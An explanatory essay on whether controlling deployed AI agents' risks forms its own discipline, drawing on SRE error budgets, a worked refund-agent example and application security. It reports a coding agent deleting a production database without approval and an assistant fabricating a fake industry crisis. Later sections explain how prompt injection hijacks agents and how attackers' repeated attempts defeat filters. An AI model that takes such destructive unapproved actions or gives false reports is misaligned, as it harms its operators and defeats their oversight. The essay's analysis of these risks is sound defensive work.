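# Is controlling the risks of deployed AI agents a distinct professional discipline?

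## What is being claimed, and what makes a field of work a discipline?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools. A tool can be any function the model can call, such as a database search, a payment request or a command that restarts a server. The model takes in the task and the record of what has happened so far, then picks an action. Ordinary software runs the action and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the task is finished or some limit stops it. A deployed agent is one with access to real data, accounts or systems, whether or not customers interact with it. For example, a coding agent that works only inside the company that built it is deployed if it holds credentials for the live database.

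A chatbot produces text for somebody to read. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, separate interactive assistants, where a user stays in the decision loop, from tool-using agents, which plan, retain information between steps and change things in the world. The practical difference is how quickly a mistake causes damage. Scott, in *Trust Engineering as a New Discipline for Builders*, an article from the business-software company Workday, describes a case at the software company PocketOS, where a coding agent on a routine task hit a credential mismatch, found an access token with broad permissions, and deleted the production database and its backups in a single call. The deletion took nine seconds and required no human approval. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a chatbot can also cause damage with words alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which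 Pan and colleagues cite, a chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about bereavement fares.

An invented example, the refund agent, will help explain the terms. A retailer uses it to read customer mail, look up orders and issue refunds. It handles 10,000 requests a month and takes about ten steps on each: it opens the message, identifies the customer, finds the order, reads the refund policy, checks the delivery record, looks for earlier refunds on the same order, decides whether to issue a refund, works out the amount, calls the payment system and writes the reply. No employee sees the ordinary cases.

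Risk control is the work of finding, limiting, detecting and repairing harm from an agent's actions. For the refund agent, finding harm means testing it with awkward messages before launch and learning, for example, that it sometimes pays a claim twice when the payment system is slow to respond. A cap on the size of each refund limits the harm. So does least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. Detection is hard because a refund to the wrong customer is technically a valid payment, so the system reports no error and appears healthy. Engineers call this a silent failure. Repair includes recovering the money and fixing whatever allowed the mistaken payment. Pan and colleagues describe much the same work when they call reliability a "lifecycle discipline" that aims to keep failures detectable, bounded in severity and recoverable.

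Some of this work happens well before any failure. VentureBeat's *Testing autonomous agents* describes "graduated autonomy", in which a new agent starts with read-only access and is allowed to make low-risk changes as it proves reliable. Such boundaries are meant to limit the damage even if the agent picks the worst action available to it.

Agents can cause harm with or without an attacker. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a US government request for information, picks out three categories of risk from that request: attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the systems they touch. A customer might hide instructions to the refund agent in an email. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The agent might also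 apply last year's refund policy to an honest request. Risk control covers both cases, but it excludes the wider effects of agents, such as those on employment, because they do not come from any particular action going wrong.

Existing fields do parts of this. Reliability engineering studies how systems fail and tries to keep failures within stated bounds. Its best-known branch in computing is site reliability engineering (SRE), which uses software engineering to keep live services within stated reliability targets. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that Google has relied on it for over twenty years to keep Search and Gmail available. Application security covers designing, testing and repairing software so that attackers cannot misuse it. Evaluation systematically tests what an agent does under stated conditions, for example on a few hundred old refund emails for which the retailer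 knows the right answers.

Infrastructure is the layer of servers, networks, identity systems and deployment tools on which the agent runs. Platform Engineering's *The Agent Reliability Score* assigns much of the responsibility for reliability to this layer. It says that in the agent failures it discusses, the model worked as designed, but the platform failed to guarantee valid information and safe actions.

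A large retailer probably employs people in all of these fields, and they could divide the work of controlling the refund agent among themselves. Those who argue for a new discipline think this division leaves something out, but they differ on what that is.

### Three claims that often travel together

- *The knowledge claim:* controlling the risks of deployed agents needs a body of knowledge and methods that the existing fields lack.
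- *The role claim:* the work needs its own job or team.
- *The profession claim:* the people who do it should hold certificates or licences, or otherwise answer to common standards.

A discipline, in the sense used here, is a field of work with its own problems, tested methods and training. A profession is a discipline that also has common standards, so a field can be a discipline without being a profession. Statistics, for example, has departments, journals and a large body of theory, but nobody needs a licence to fit a regression. Someone can therefore believe that agents pose new technical problems that engineers should study properly, and still think a licensing board would be a waste of time.

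The role claim is largely independent of the claim that the field has new knowledge. A company might set up an agent-risk team because the workload is large, or because someone must be on call at night, and the team might use only methods from SRE and security. Its existence would then not be evidence of new knowledge. New knowledge might also spread through existing teams without anyone changing job title, much as most programmers learned to use version control as part of their existing jobs.

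LangChain's *Agent Engineering* takes this position. It calls agent engineering "a new discipline" but says that it "isn't a new job title", describing it as a set of responsibilities for existing software, platform, product and data teams. LangChain thus accepts the knowledge claim and rejects the role claim. The profession claim then has little support, because there is no separate role to certify.

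### Who makes the claims, and under what names

The name closest to the older fields is AI reliability engineering (AIRE or AiRE). The blog post *AiRE* traces it to Denys Vasyliev, a site reliability engineer, and notes that Liz Fong-Jones credits another engineer, Todd Underwood, as "the original AiRE". It also reports that Phil Calcado doubted early on that any of this differs from existing practice in distributed systems. On whether AiRE is a new role or site reliability engineering under a new name, the post concludes "Probably both".

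The abstract of Vasyliev's talk *AIRe* calls new approaches crucial but then offers "SRE practices specifically tailored for AI", so it claims to adapt existing practices more than to invent new ones. Todd Underwood's career also suggests adaptation. According to the biography for his talk *SRE for AI and AI for SRE*, he founded Google's machine-learning reliability teams and co-wrote a book on applying SRE principles to machine learning. Data Center Dynamics reported in *Former Google and OpenAI SRE Todd Underwood joins Anthropic* that he then joined the AI company to build a team named AI Reliability Engineering.

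That team's work differs from risk control. Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, AI Reliability Engineering* (2026) describes making the delivery of its Claude models to users more reliable, from the software kit through the network to the chips. The refund agent could pay the wrong people all month even if the service never went down. LangChain likewise says an agent can have 99.99% uptime and still be "off the rails".

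Ewerlof, in *AI Reliability Engineering*, uses the name to argue against the knowledge claim. A practising SRE, he writes that AI "isn't fundamentally different" from the unpredictable components that reliability engineers already handle, and that the industry keeps rediscovering their patterns. Repeating one prompt until an agent reaches its goal is, on his account, a simplified form of the old retry pattern, and wrapping the model in deterministic code is the guardrail pattern. SRE, he says, has always been about building systems more reliable than their parts. His examples do show that old patterns fit. They do not show that the old patterns are enough, and a retry is a good illustration of the gap, since retrying a failed page load is harmless and retrying a refund may pay it twice. (Reliability engineers know about that hazard too, which is rather his point.)

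LangChain defines agent engineering as "refining non-deterministic LLM systems into reliable production experiences", where LLM stands for large language model and non-deterministic means that the same input can produce different behaviour. Agent engineering combines three skillsets, which are product thinking, engineering and data science. It is wider than risk control because it includes prompt writing and interface design, and narrower because security is not one of the three skillsets. LangChain also recommends shipping an agent after reasonable tests and learning from what happens in use. This may be sensible for an agent that summarises documents, but if the agent pays out money, the retailer is exposed to losses while it learns, and somebody has to decide how much it can afford to lose.

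Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, describes an "Agentic Engineer", a "distinct professional archetype". He bases it on three changes: the unit of work is a supervised agent workflow instead of a piece of code, correctness is measured by success rates instead of pass or fail, and engineers are accountable for an outcome instead of for what they wrote. He also maps the role's skills onto existing competency standards, which brings him nearer to the profession claim than LangChain, though still far from a case for licensing. Yet he says that the role overlaps substantially with ordinary software engineering and differs in weighting, and he presents his fourteen-point comparison of the two roles as an analytical scaffold that nobody has validated empirically. A difference in weighting is a fair argument for a separate job but a weaker one for a separate body of knowledge.

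Scott uses the term "trust engineering" and calls it a new discipline in the article's title, but assigns the work to developers, who should decide what an agent can see, which tools it can call and when a person must step in, long before any compliance review. Arize's *Agent reliability* adds "harness engineering", for work on the software that surrounds the model. Pan and colleagues propose no new name. They hold that established reliability methods remain a usable foundation, and that new measurements and safeguards are urgently needed. This is a partial form of the knowledge claim, and perhaps the easiest version to defend.

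Several of these proponents sell related products. LangChain and Arize sell software for tracing and evaluating agents, and Workday sells business software that includes agents. These companies gain if buyers come to believe that the tools and staff they already have cannot do the job. Ewerlof, who says the existing tools are enough, also has a commercial interest, selling a newsletter subscription and a book on reliability engineering and running workshops on it. Strong claims of novelty also come from people who are not vendors, such as Alenezi, who calls the change a "paradigm shift", while Pan and colleagues mostly adapt established methods. A vendor's interest is still a reason to give little weight to the word "discipline" in its headline and more to any specific method it describes, because others can try the method.

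### Four tests

Two lines of writing help to decide when a field counts as a discipline. In the sociology of professions, Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) is a study of how occupations win control over kinds of work. In "Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software" (1990), Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether software development had become engineering. Neither work provides a checklist for a case like this one, but four tests follow from them fairly directly.

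The field needs a distinct problem. The review *The system of professions* summarises Abbott's model, in which professions compete for jurisdiction over solvable problems. Jurisdiction means accepted control over a type of work. A field can't gain it over a problem that nobody can solve or that a neighbouring field already solves.

One candidate is the problem of defining reliability for agents. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) holds that the terms of this definition are currently ill-defined for agents. For the refund agent, it is unclear whether paying the right amount but telling the customer something false about the next order counts as a failure, whether the retailer should count failures per email or per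 step, and whether last month's record is still evidence after the supplier updates the model. But the same paper treats these as matters to formalise in time, and points out that software reliability engineering also began with simple defect counts before its theory matured. An open problem may be the start of a new field or unfinished work in an existing one. To pass this test, there should be evidence that competent people from the existing fields still cannot solve the problem when given time and access.

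The field also needs methods that work across employers. Shaw, in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, says that engineering uses codified knowledge to let "ordinary people" do what formerly required virtuosos. InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a report of one of her talks, lists her characteristics of engineering, including reference materials that make knowledge and experience available. Her slides add that analysis of a design predicts the properties of the finished thing. A method for the refund agent meets this standard if a stranger at another retailer can follow the written version and know roughly, before launch, how often the agent will pay wrongly. A rule that one gifted engineer applies successfully at one company does not. Shaw called the phrase "software engineering", which spread after a NATO conference in 1968, "Aspiration, not description", and the same is true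 of the newer names.

The third requirement is a training route, because a method that only its inventors can use will not spread. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on Abbott, describes expertise as the result of formal training and the basis for licensure. Shaw's list of ways to pass on knowledge is broader and includes handbooks, textbooks and standards, and she notes that modern software relies more on tools and frameworks with the knowledge built in. So the lack of a university degree would not defeat the case for a discipline. Heavy dependence on tools does raise a difficulty, because a newcomer who learns the work from one vendor's product may learn only how to use that product.

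Finally, someone must be recognised as responsible for the work. Abbott describes professions competing for this responsibility, as social workers and psychiatrists did over the right to treat the mentally ill. A licence alone is poor evidence of a profession. Abbott observes that any occupation can obtain one, and gives beauticians as an example. In his view, abstract knowledge sets a profession apart, because it lets the profession redefine its problems and take on new ones. Recognition also comes in degrees. If the retailer's organisation chart names one person as answerable for the refund agent's mistakes, and that person has the authority to switch the agent off, this recognition within one firm is enough for the role claim. The profession claim requires that a customer, an insurer or a court be able to name the standard this person should have met.

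## How much of site reliability engineering carries over to AI agents?

Site reliability engineers assume that some failures will happen, and their central method is to agree in advance how many to allow. A team first chooses a service level indicator (SLI), a number that shows whether the service works for its users. In an example from Microsoft, the indicator for an online shop is the number of successful checkouts divided by the number attempted. It falls when customers cannot pay, but not when a server is merely busy. The team then sets a service level objective (SLO), which is a target for that number over a period, say 99.5% over a month. The error budget is the share of failures the target allows, in this case one checkout in 200.

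While some of the budget remains, developers can release new features freely. When failures have used it up, the team holds back releases and works on reliability until the indicator recovers. Because this rule is set in advance, developers and the people on call don't have to argue about releases after every bad week. The last part of the method is the blameless postmortem, a written review of an incident focused on causes in the system rather than on who made a mistake. The theory is that engineers who fear punishment will withhold details everyone else needs.

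For the refund agent, a natural indicator is the share of requests that end with the right decision, the right amount and the right customer. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, write an agent's error budget as

B = (1 − SLO) × N

where N is the number of decisions in the period. With an SLO of 99% and 10,000 requests a month, B comes to 100 failures.

Teams also watch how fast they use up the error budget. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for applying SRE to agents, defines a burn rate of 1.0 as using the budget at the pace the SLO allows. The refund agent handles about 333 requests a day, so a rate of 1.0 is a little over three failures a day. Twenty failures a day is a burn rate of 6, which would use up the month's budget in five days. Microsoft's default settings trigger a warning at a rate of 2 and a critical alert at 10. The retailer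 would respond by postponing changes, such as a rewritten prompt or a newer model, until it had found the fault. Up to this point, the practice is the same for an agent as for other software.

### Ten steps at 99% each

The SLO applies to a whole request, and the agent takes about ten steps to handle one. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, all ten succeed only 90.4% of the time (0.99^10). That means about 956 failed requests a month against a budget of 100. To stay within that budget, the retailer needs each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time, since 0.999^10 is about 0.99.

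Steps are independent if a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. The calculation also assumes that one failed step spoils the whole request. Real steps are rarely independent, since an email about two orders at once may confuse the agent at several points. If all ten steps fail on the same 1% of requests, the overall success rate stays at 99%. If no request has more than one failure, 10% of requests fail and the rate falls to 90%. For ten steps that are each right 99% of the time, the true rate therefore lies between 90% and 99%, and assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range. An agent that notices a mismatched order number and looks again will do better still.

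Correlated failures are a bigger problem. If requests fail independently, an agent that handles about 10,000 requests a month with a true success rate of 99% will have roughly 80 to 120 failures in nearly every month. But suppose the agent were perfect for 99 days and failed every request on the hundredth because someone had loaded last year's refund policy. Its average over the 100 days would also be 99%, but that one day would use up more than three months' error budget, so a monthly average describes such an agent poorly.

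Shared models are another source of correlation. The retailer might have a second agent check the first. If each misses one wrong refund in ten, and their misses are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. If they run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, the second check may add nothing. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different base models wherever a failure would be serious. In a small illustration from their own research, they used a language model to sort reports of agent failures and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two differently worded prompts to the same model produced agreement of 0.83. When a model from another provider was given one of those prompts, agreement was only 0.643. They take the 0.83 as a sign that the procedure is robust, but warn against treating the two sets of results as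 independent opinions.

### Where the method strains

An SLO depends on the team's ability to count failures. A broken web page usually produces an error code, which a program can count. On the package page for Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the software that accompanies the specification, the standard example is a dashboard showing "HTTP 200" (the web's code for success) and "all green" while the agent approves a fraudulent transaction. To know that a refund was wrong, someone has to compare it with the right answer.

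That comparison takes labour, often comes late and can be biased. Customers complain when the agent refuses a refund they deserve, but very few report receiving one they didn't deserve, so an indicator built on complaints will miss the errors that cost the retailer most. A random audit of refunds avoids this bias, but a small audit finds too few failures to show whether the agent is within its budget. A second language model could act as judge instead, as in Microsoft's default indicator of false statements, but this brings back the problem of shared blind spots.

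Counting failures also gives them all equal weight. Microsoft's error budget records each event as a time and a good or bad mark, so a $5,000 refund to a fraudster uses up as much of the budget as a reply that gives the wrong delivery date. Ordinary services have this problem too, but a count is a fair substitute for harm there because one failed page load usually does about as much harm as the next, whereas wrongful refunds can differ in cost by a factor of a thousand.

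When the supplier updates the model, the retailer's agent may behave differently on every request, even though the retailer's own code hasn't changed. A budget measured over 30 days will then mix two different agents. If the update came on day 20, two thirds of the record describes an agent that is no longer in use. It is probably sensible to restart the measurement at each update, but this leaves the retailer with very little data just when it most wants it.

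Repair can be slow as well. A reliability engineer usually starts by restoring the previous version, but a retailer may not have that option if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead on safety for Google's Gemini models, describes the supplier's side in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of the company's SRE podcast. Engineers can block the exact wording of a harmful request almost at once, but a slight rephrasing gets around the block. Ordinary extra training takes weeks. His team can also retrain the model on a narrow point in a couple of hours and deploy it in a couple more.

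### Failures that nobody sees

The most detailed evidence on silent failures in a live agent comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a personal assistant that Wu built and runs on a single Mac. The assistant sends messages and digests over WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and uses eight model providers. Wu included all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached live use, stayed hidden for a time while all automated indicators were green, and ended with a full root-cause review. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

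| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An old command shell on the live machine disarmed a watchdog's own alarm |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota at a model provider reached the operator as "Bad Gateway" |
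| Fabrication | 4 | The agent reported an industry crisis that did not exist |
| Skipped operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A new daily job passed its tests and never ran, because nobody had put it on the schedule |

An error can turn into a plausible message. In one case, a malformed character broke a request to a model, and a logging function wrote the resulting error into the channel from which the next program read its data. A language model that was supposed to find themes in that data received error messages instead, and wrote a confident analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The user received it as a routine digest. The most important fix was to change one redirection symbol so that log messages went elsewhere. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible".

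The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, yet in about 70% of cases a person noticed the failure because something the agent had sent read oddly. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and judged that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while the checks added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring.

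Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The collection includes only incidents that the automated indicators had missed, so those checks were almost certain to score zero, as Wu concedes for the unit tests. The system has one operator, perhaps an unusually attentive one, and the count leaves out failures that no one has noticed yet. Wu and the AI model Claude classified the incidents together, without independent reviewers, and Claude drafted the paper. The assistant mostly writes messages, so none of the frequencies should be applied to an agent that pays out money, and Wu does not claim that they can be.

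The categories are more useful than the frequencies. Most of the 22 incidents were familiar kinds of failure. Reliability engineers already know "gray failure", in which part of a cloud system degrades while its monitors show it as healthy, and Wu traces the environment, error-swallowing and operational categories back to it. The 60-day failure was a backup that could not write to an external disk. Only four incidents involved fabrication, and in one of those a fallback script that used no model output leftover headings as a weekly review.

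Language models did cause trouble outside the fabrication category, though. In one incident, the agent saved a note saying "task complete" in a file that the surrounding software used as a control switch. For the next 13 hours, the agent answered every message with a code that the system deleted before sending, so the user received nothing. Conventional software seldom chooses its own file names, so an experienced reliability engineer might not have thought to test for this failure, but would probably have found the cause quickly once someone noticed the silence.

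### Budgets for severity, authority and autonomy

Since a plain count ignores the size of the harm, one proposal is to keep several budgets. The blog post *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* sets out four levels of severity and recommends pausing new features when any level's budget is spent. It gives no figures beyond "effectively zero" for the worst level and reports no trial. For the refund agent the scheme might look like this, with invented allowances:

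| Level | Failure at the retailer | Monthly allowance |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1: unauthorised action that is irreversible or affects outsiders | The agent pays more than its permitted maximum | 0 |
| SEV-2: wrong action, reversible | It pays twice, and the retailer recovers the money | 20 |
| SEV-3: task fails safely | It gives up and tells the customer that a person will reply | 300 |
| SEV-4: inefficiency | It looks up the same order four times | 1,000 |

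The levels have a gap. A refund within the agent's limit that goes to the wrong customer, who then spends it, is authorised and irreversible, so it fits neither of the top two levels. Rewriting the definitions can fix this. It is also easy to add monetary amounts to the scheme. For example, if the retailer caps every refund at $200, 20 wrong payments cost at most $4,000, provided the agent stays within its limit.

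An allowance of zero leaves nothing to trade against speed. Microsoft's specification sets a default target of 100% for compliance with policy, which leaves a budget of zero, and it treats a budget as exhausted once consumption equals or exceeds the total. Taken literally, these rules mean the budget for that indicator is exhausted before the agent does anything. For the worst failures, the retailer needs a barrier that makes the action impossible, such as a payment system that rejects refunds above the cap.

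Policy compliance is one of several indicators meant to show whether an agent stays within its authority. Microsoft also measures how often the agent picks the correct tool (default target 99.9%) and how long the chain gets when agents pass a task on to one another (at most three links). Authority is easier to monitor than correctness, because a program can compare a payment with a written limit when the agent attempts it. But an $80 payment to the wrong customer breaks no limit, so the retailer needs indicators of both authority and correctness.

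The most ambitious adaptation ties the agent's freedom to its record. Telukunta and colleagues count invented or out-of-scope actions, breaches of policy and cost overruns against the error budget alongside ordinary failures. They then make autonomy a function of what remains:

a(t) = g(B remaining at time t)

Here, g never decreases as the remaining budget grows. With most of its budget left, the refund agent might pay up to $200 without approval. With half the budget gone, that limit might drop to $50, and once the budget is spent, a person would approve every payment. Telukunta and colleagues believe this is new as an explicit governance mechanism.

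On Microsoft's open-source blog, an employee who posts as mosiddi writes in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) that the software restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. The refund agent takes about 100,000 steps a month. If each counts as an action, it could commit 1,000 violations before the restriction applied. Some of those would presumably be attempts the software had already blocked, but the allowance is still generous. The draft specification instead requires 100% compliance, but its default response to an exhausted budget is only to send an alert.

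Tying an agent's autonomy to an error budget has a serious weakness, because failures that nobody detects don't count against the budget. An agent whose mistakes are hard to see will appear to be well within its budget and will be given more autonomy. The longest failure Wu reports lasted 60 days, twice the length of Microsoft's default budget window, so it might not have counted against the budget for the month in which it began.

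Staff also have to be ready to take over when the agent's budget runs out. If the refund agent exhausts its budget on the tenth of the month, about 6,700 remaining requests go to staff at 333 a day. Telukunta and colleagues require that human capacity, multiplied by the help from supervising tools, be enough at peak load. A retailer that cut its refund team when it introduced the agent would not meet that condition. A budget also takes effect only after failures have happened, so it can't prevent something like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

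### Has anyone tested these schemes?

No published trial has shown how much of site reliability engineering (SRE) carries over to AI agents. The CASE framework from Telukunta and colleagues applies control theory to single agents, complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics to teams of people and agents, and engineering operations to whole fleets. SRE supplies only the last of these four layers. Telukunta and colleagues hold that SRE is insufficient for agents but that older sciences already contain what it lacks, which complicates the claim that controlling agents requires a distinct body of knowledge.

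Telukunta and colleagues support their framework with three studies of public material. They sorted 62 reported agent failures and found that 82% involved more than one of the framework's layers. None of the 22 software tools they examined for running agents fully covered interactions between agents. All 35 publicly described deployments they scored fell into the lowest band of the framework's maturity scale. These studies may show that current practice is patchy, although the layers and the scale come from the framework itself. The studies do not compare agents whose autonomy follows an error budget with agents whose autonomy does not. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the framework's mechanisms in very large companies, and they report that override and rollback procedures stayed useful only when staff rehearsed them. They give no before-and-after failure counts, and they ask other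 organisations to try the assessment themselves.

Unlike most proposals, Agent SRE is working software. It belongs to a set of open-source programs that Microsoft announced in April 2026 in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, and it is still in public preview. (Azure SRE Agent is a separate product, which Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent documentation* describes as an assistant for diagnosing faults in live systems.) The package page reports 1,257 passing tests, but these show only that the code behaves as its developers intended, not that agents running under it do less harm. Neither the page nor mosiddi's article gives results from live use.

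The specification also has an error in its printed formula for the burn rate, which divides the share of failed events by the budget per second. An agent failing at exactly the permitted rate should score 1.0, but over a 30-day window the formula gives about 2.6 million. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it would not last long if many teams were using the specification.

### What Google's engineers say about their part

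Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in Google's *AI in SRE*, want reliability engineers to stop handling routine incidents themselves and become "architects of AI safety" who set the limits within which agents act, collect expert-verified examples of correct responses, and oversee how the agents behave. The agents they describe do reliability work inside Google. One of them, AI Operator, receives an alert, looks for the cause and chooses a remedy. It acts alone on minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations.

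A separate control program sits between AI Operator and the live systems. It does a dry run of the proposed change and checks that the change relates to an open incident. If the risk looks high, it automatically sends the request to a person. Engineers can also halt every agent at once with what the company calls a "Red Button". The risk assessment accounts for the time of day, other incidents and the state of the error budget, so it is close to the loop that CASE proposes. But this error budget appears to belong to the service that the agent is repairing, whereas in CASE the agent's own mistakes use up the budget, which is harder to set up.

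Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how often it chose wrongly. They also report that a diagnostic tool that suggests causes shortened the time to contain an incident by 10%, and one that assembles dashboards automatically shortened it by about 44%. Both tools inform people and leave most decisions to them. After AI Operator acts, it waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. The refund agent lacks this advantage because no alert clears when a refund reaches the right person.

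The guests on Google's podcast episode, Ferreira and the product manager Parker Barnes, work on the safety of Gemini models and are not reliability engineers, so their remarks show what safety staff would like from SRE. Barnes wants reliability engineers to write a few pointed tests for the worst outcomes and run them every time. He also thinks they should be able to see everything the model receives, because several people may have given it contradictory instructions. And he recommends watching for drift. If a safety filter that normally blocks 5% of content starts blocking 10%, something has probably changed. Matt Siegler, one of the hosts, replies that his field has practised these principles for 20 years. However, much of the episode is about what models say, and it is less useful on what agents do with credentials.

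### Do the laboratories publish reliability targets?

Kurson claims in *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Their Operational Reliability Isn't* that no AI laboratory publishes an SLO with a numerical target for its agents or commits to an error budget. The claim is plausible but unverified. The article describes no survey behind it, and Kurson writes for Nobl9, which sells SLO software and would benefit if laboratories and their customers began to want such targets. A single published target would refute the claim, but the documents discussed here do not contain one. Microsoft's numbers are default settings for other people's agents, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues state no target for AI Operator. These documents do not cover every laboratory's contracts and documentation, so a target may exist elsewhere.

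Even if this is true, it may matter less than Kurson suggests. A laboratory cannot promise that an agent will apply a retailer's refund policy correctly, because it doesn't control the policy, the tools or the customers' emails. The retailer has to set that SLO itself. A supplier could reasonably offer notice of model changes and a measured rate on a standard set of tasks, which would at least give the retailer a starting point for its own error budget.

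Kurson does propose indicators that a buyer could collect now, such as the cost of each resolved task, how often users correct the agent, and how many turns it needs to recover after a correction. These suit an assistant that a person is actively using, but the refund agent could score well on all of them while paying the wrong people.

### What transfers, what needs adapting and what is missing

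The habits around incidents transfer unchanged. Wu's reviews separate the trigger of a failure from the flaw that spread it and the gap that hid it, and in that system every recurrence followed a repair that had addressed only the trigger. Nothing in this analysis is specific to agents. The practice of deliberately breaking a system to test its monitoring also carries over. Wu does this to prove that each check fires, and found that 67 checks had been running empty code for months.

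Staged release needs some adjustment. Under Microsoft's sample plan, a new version receives all requests for an hour without acting on them, then handles 5% of live traffic for two hours and 25% for four hours. The old version is restored automatically if failures use up the error budget too fast. At the refund agent's volume, 5% of two hours' traffic is one or two requests, so the retailer would have to stretch the stages to days or weeks, or test on old emails. Indicators and budgets need more adjustment, because they have to reflect how serious a failure is and whether the agent was allowed to act at all, and the count has to restart after a model update.

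The main thing missing is an easy and trustworthy way to tell whether an action was right. Wu's best way of detecting faults was to read the agent's output for half an hour a week. A language model given the same task found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it also wrongly reported a complete message as truncated. Evidence that budget-controlled autonomy reduces harm is also missing. A company with several similar agents could gather it by applying such a rule to only some of them.

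An error budget also assumes that failures occur at an underlying rate that the team can measure and then reduce. An attacker who finds an email that makes the agent pay, for instance through prompt injection, will send it again, and the failure rate then depends on how many emails the attacker sends.

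## How much of application security carries over to AI agents?

Application security assumes an attacker who chooses what to send. For example, a fraudster looks for emails that an AI refund agent handles badly and sends only those.

The work usually begins with a threat model, a written account of what an attacker would want, who might try and where they could get in. The refund agent controls money and can see customers' addresses. Strangers, dishonest customers and perhaps an employee might want these, and they could get in through any text the agent reads, including a courier's note on a delivery record. Developers then separate trusted input from untrusted input, so that text from outsiders cannot act as a command. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains if that separation fails. Testers attack the system before launch, and developers patch any holes found later.

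Threat modelling and least privilege need little change for agents. Separating inputs and patching holes are much harder, because of prompt injection.

### Why the usual repair fails

Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, and carelessly written ones build each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into the name field, which changes what the command does and may let the visitor read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value, so this one change protects against every possible input, including those nobody has thought of yet.

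In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C warns security staff that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The retailer's policy and the customer's email reach the model as a single run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next one. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give the retailer's instructions priority, or screen for suspicious messages. These measures make attacks harder, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

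"Confused deputy" is an older security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. A conventional confused deputy can be fixed, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to constrain its actions with ordinary code, log enough to notice an attacker practising, and drop the project if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C's article also repeats a rule from an online exchange between developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

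Applying this rule strictly would substantially limit what the refund agent can do. A customer can file a claim but cannot pay herself a refund, so an agent that has opened her email should only be able to file a claim. Ordinary code would check the claim and make the payment. The retailer could write such code for a parcel that never arrived, because the delivery record largely shows whether the claim is valid. It would struggle to write code for a customer who says the colour looked different in the photograph, and cases like hers are the reason for using an agent. The rule is sound, but it would make the agent less useful to the retailer.

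### What a 99% filter is worth

Suppose the retailer buys a filter that stops 99% of malicious emails. If an attacker sends n emails and each has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 300 emails it is 95%. The retailer can try to lower the success rate per email, but the attacker chooses how many to send, and each one costs almost nothing.

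Once an email works, the attacker can send it again from other accounts. Refunds are capped at $200, so 50 of them can cost $10,000 while using only half the agent's monthly error budget.

An attacker who learns from rejections does better than the formula predicts. If each failure raised the next email's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, the hundredth email would have only about an 11% chance, but the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeded would be 99.8%.

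Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the danger. The table compares published results for Anthropic's Claude models with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the other two from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

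| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, general test | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, same general test | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |

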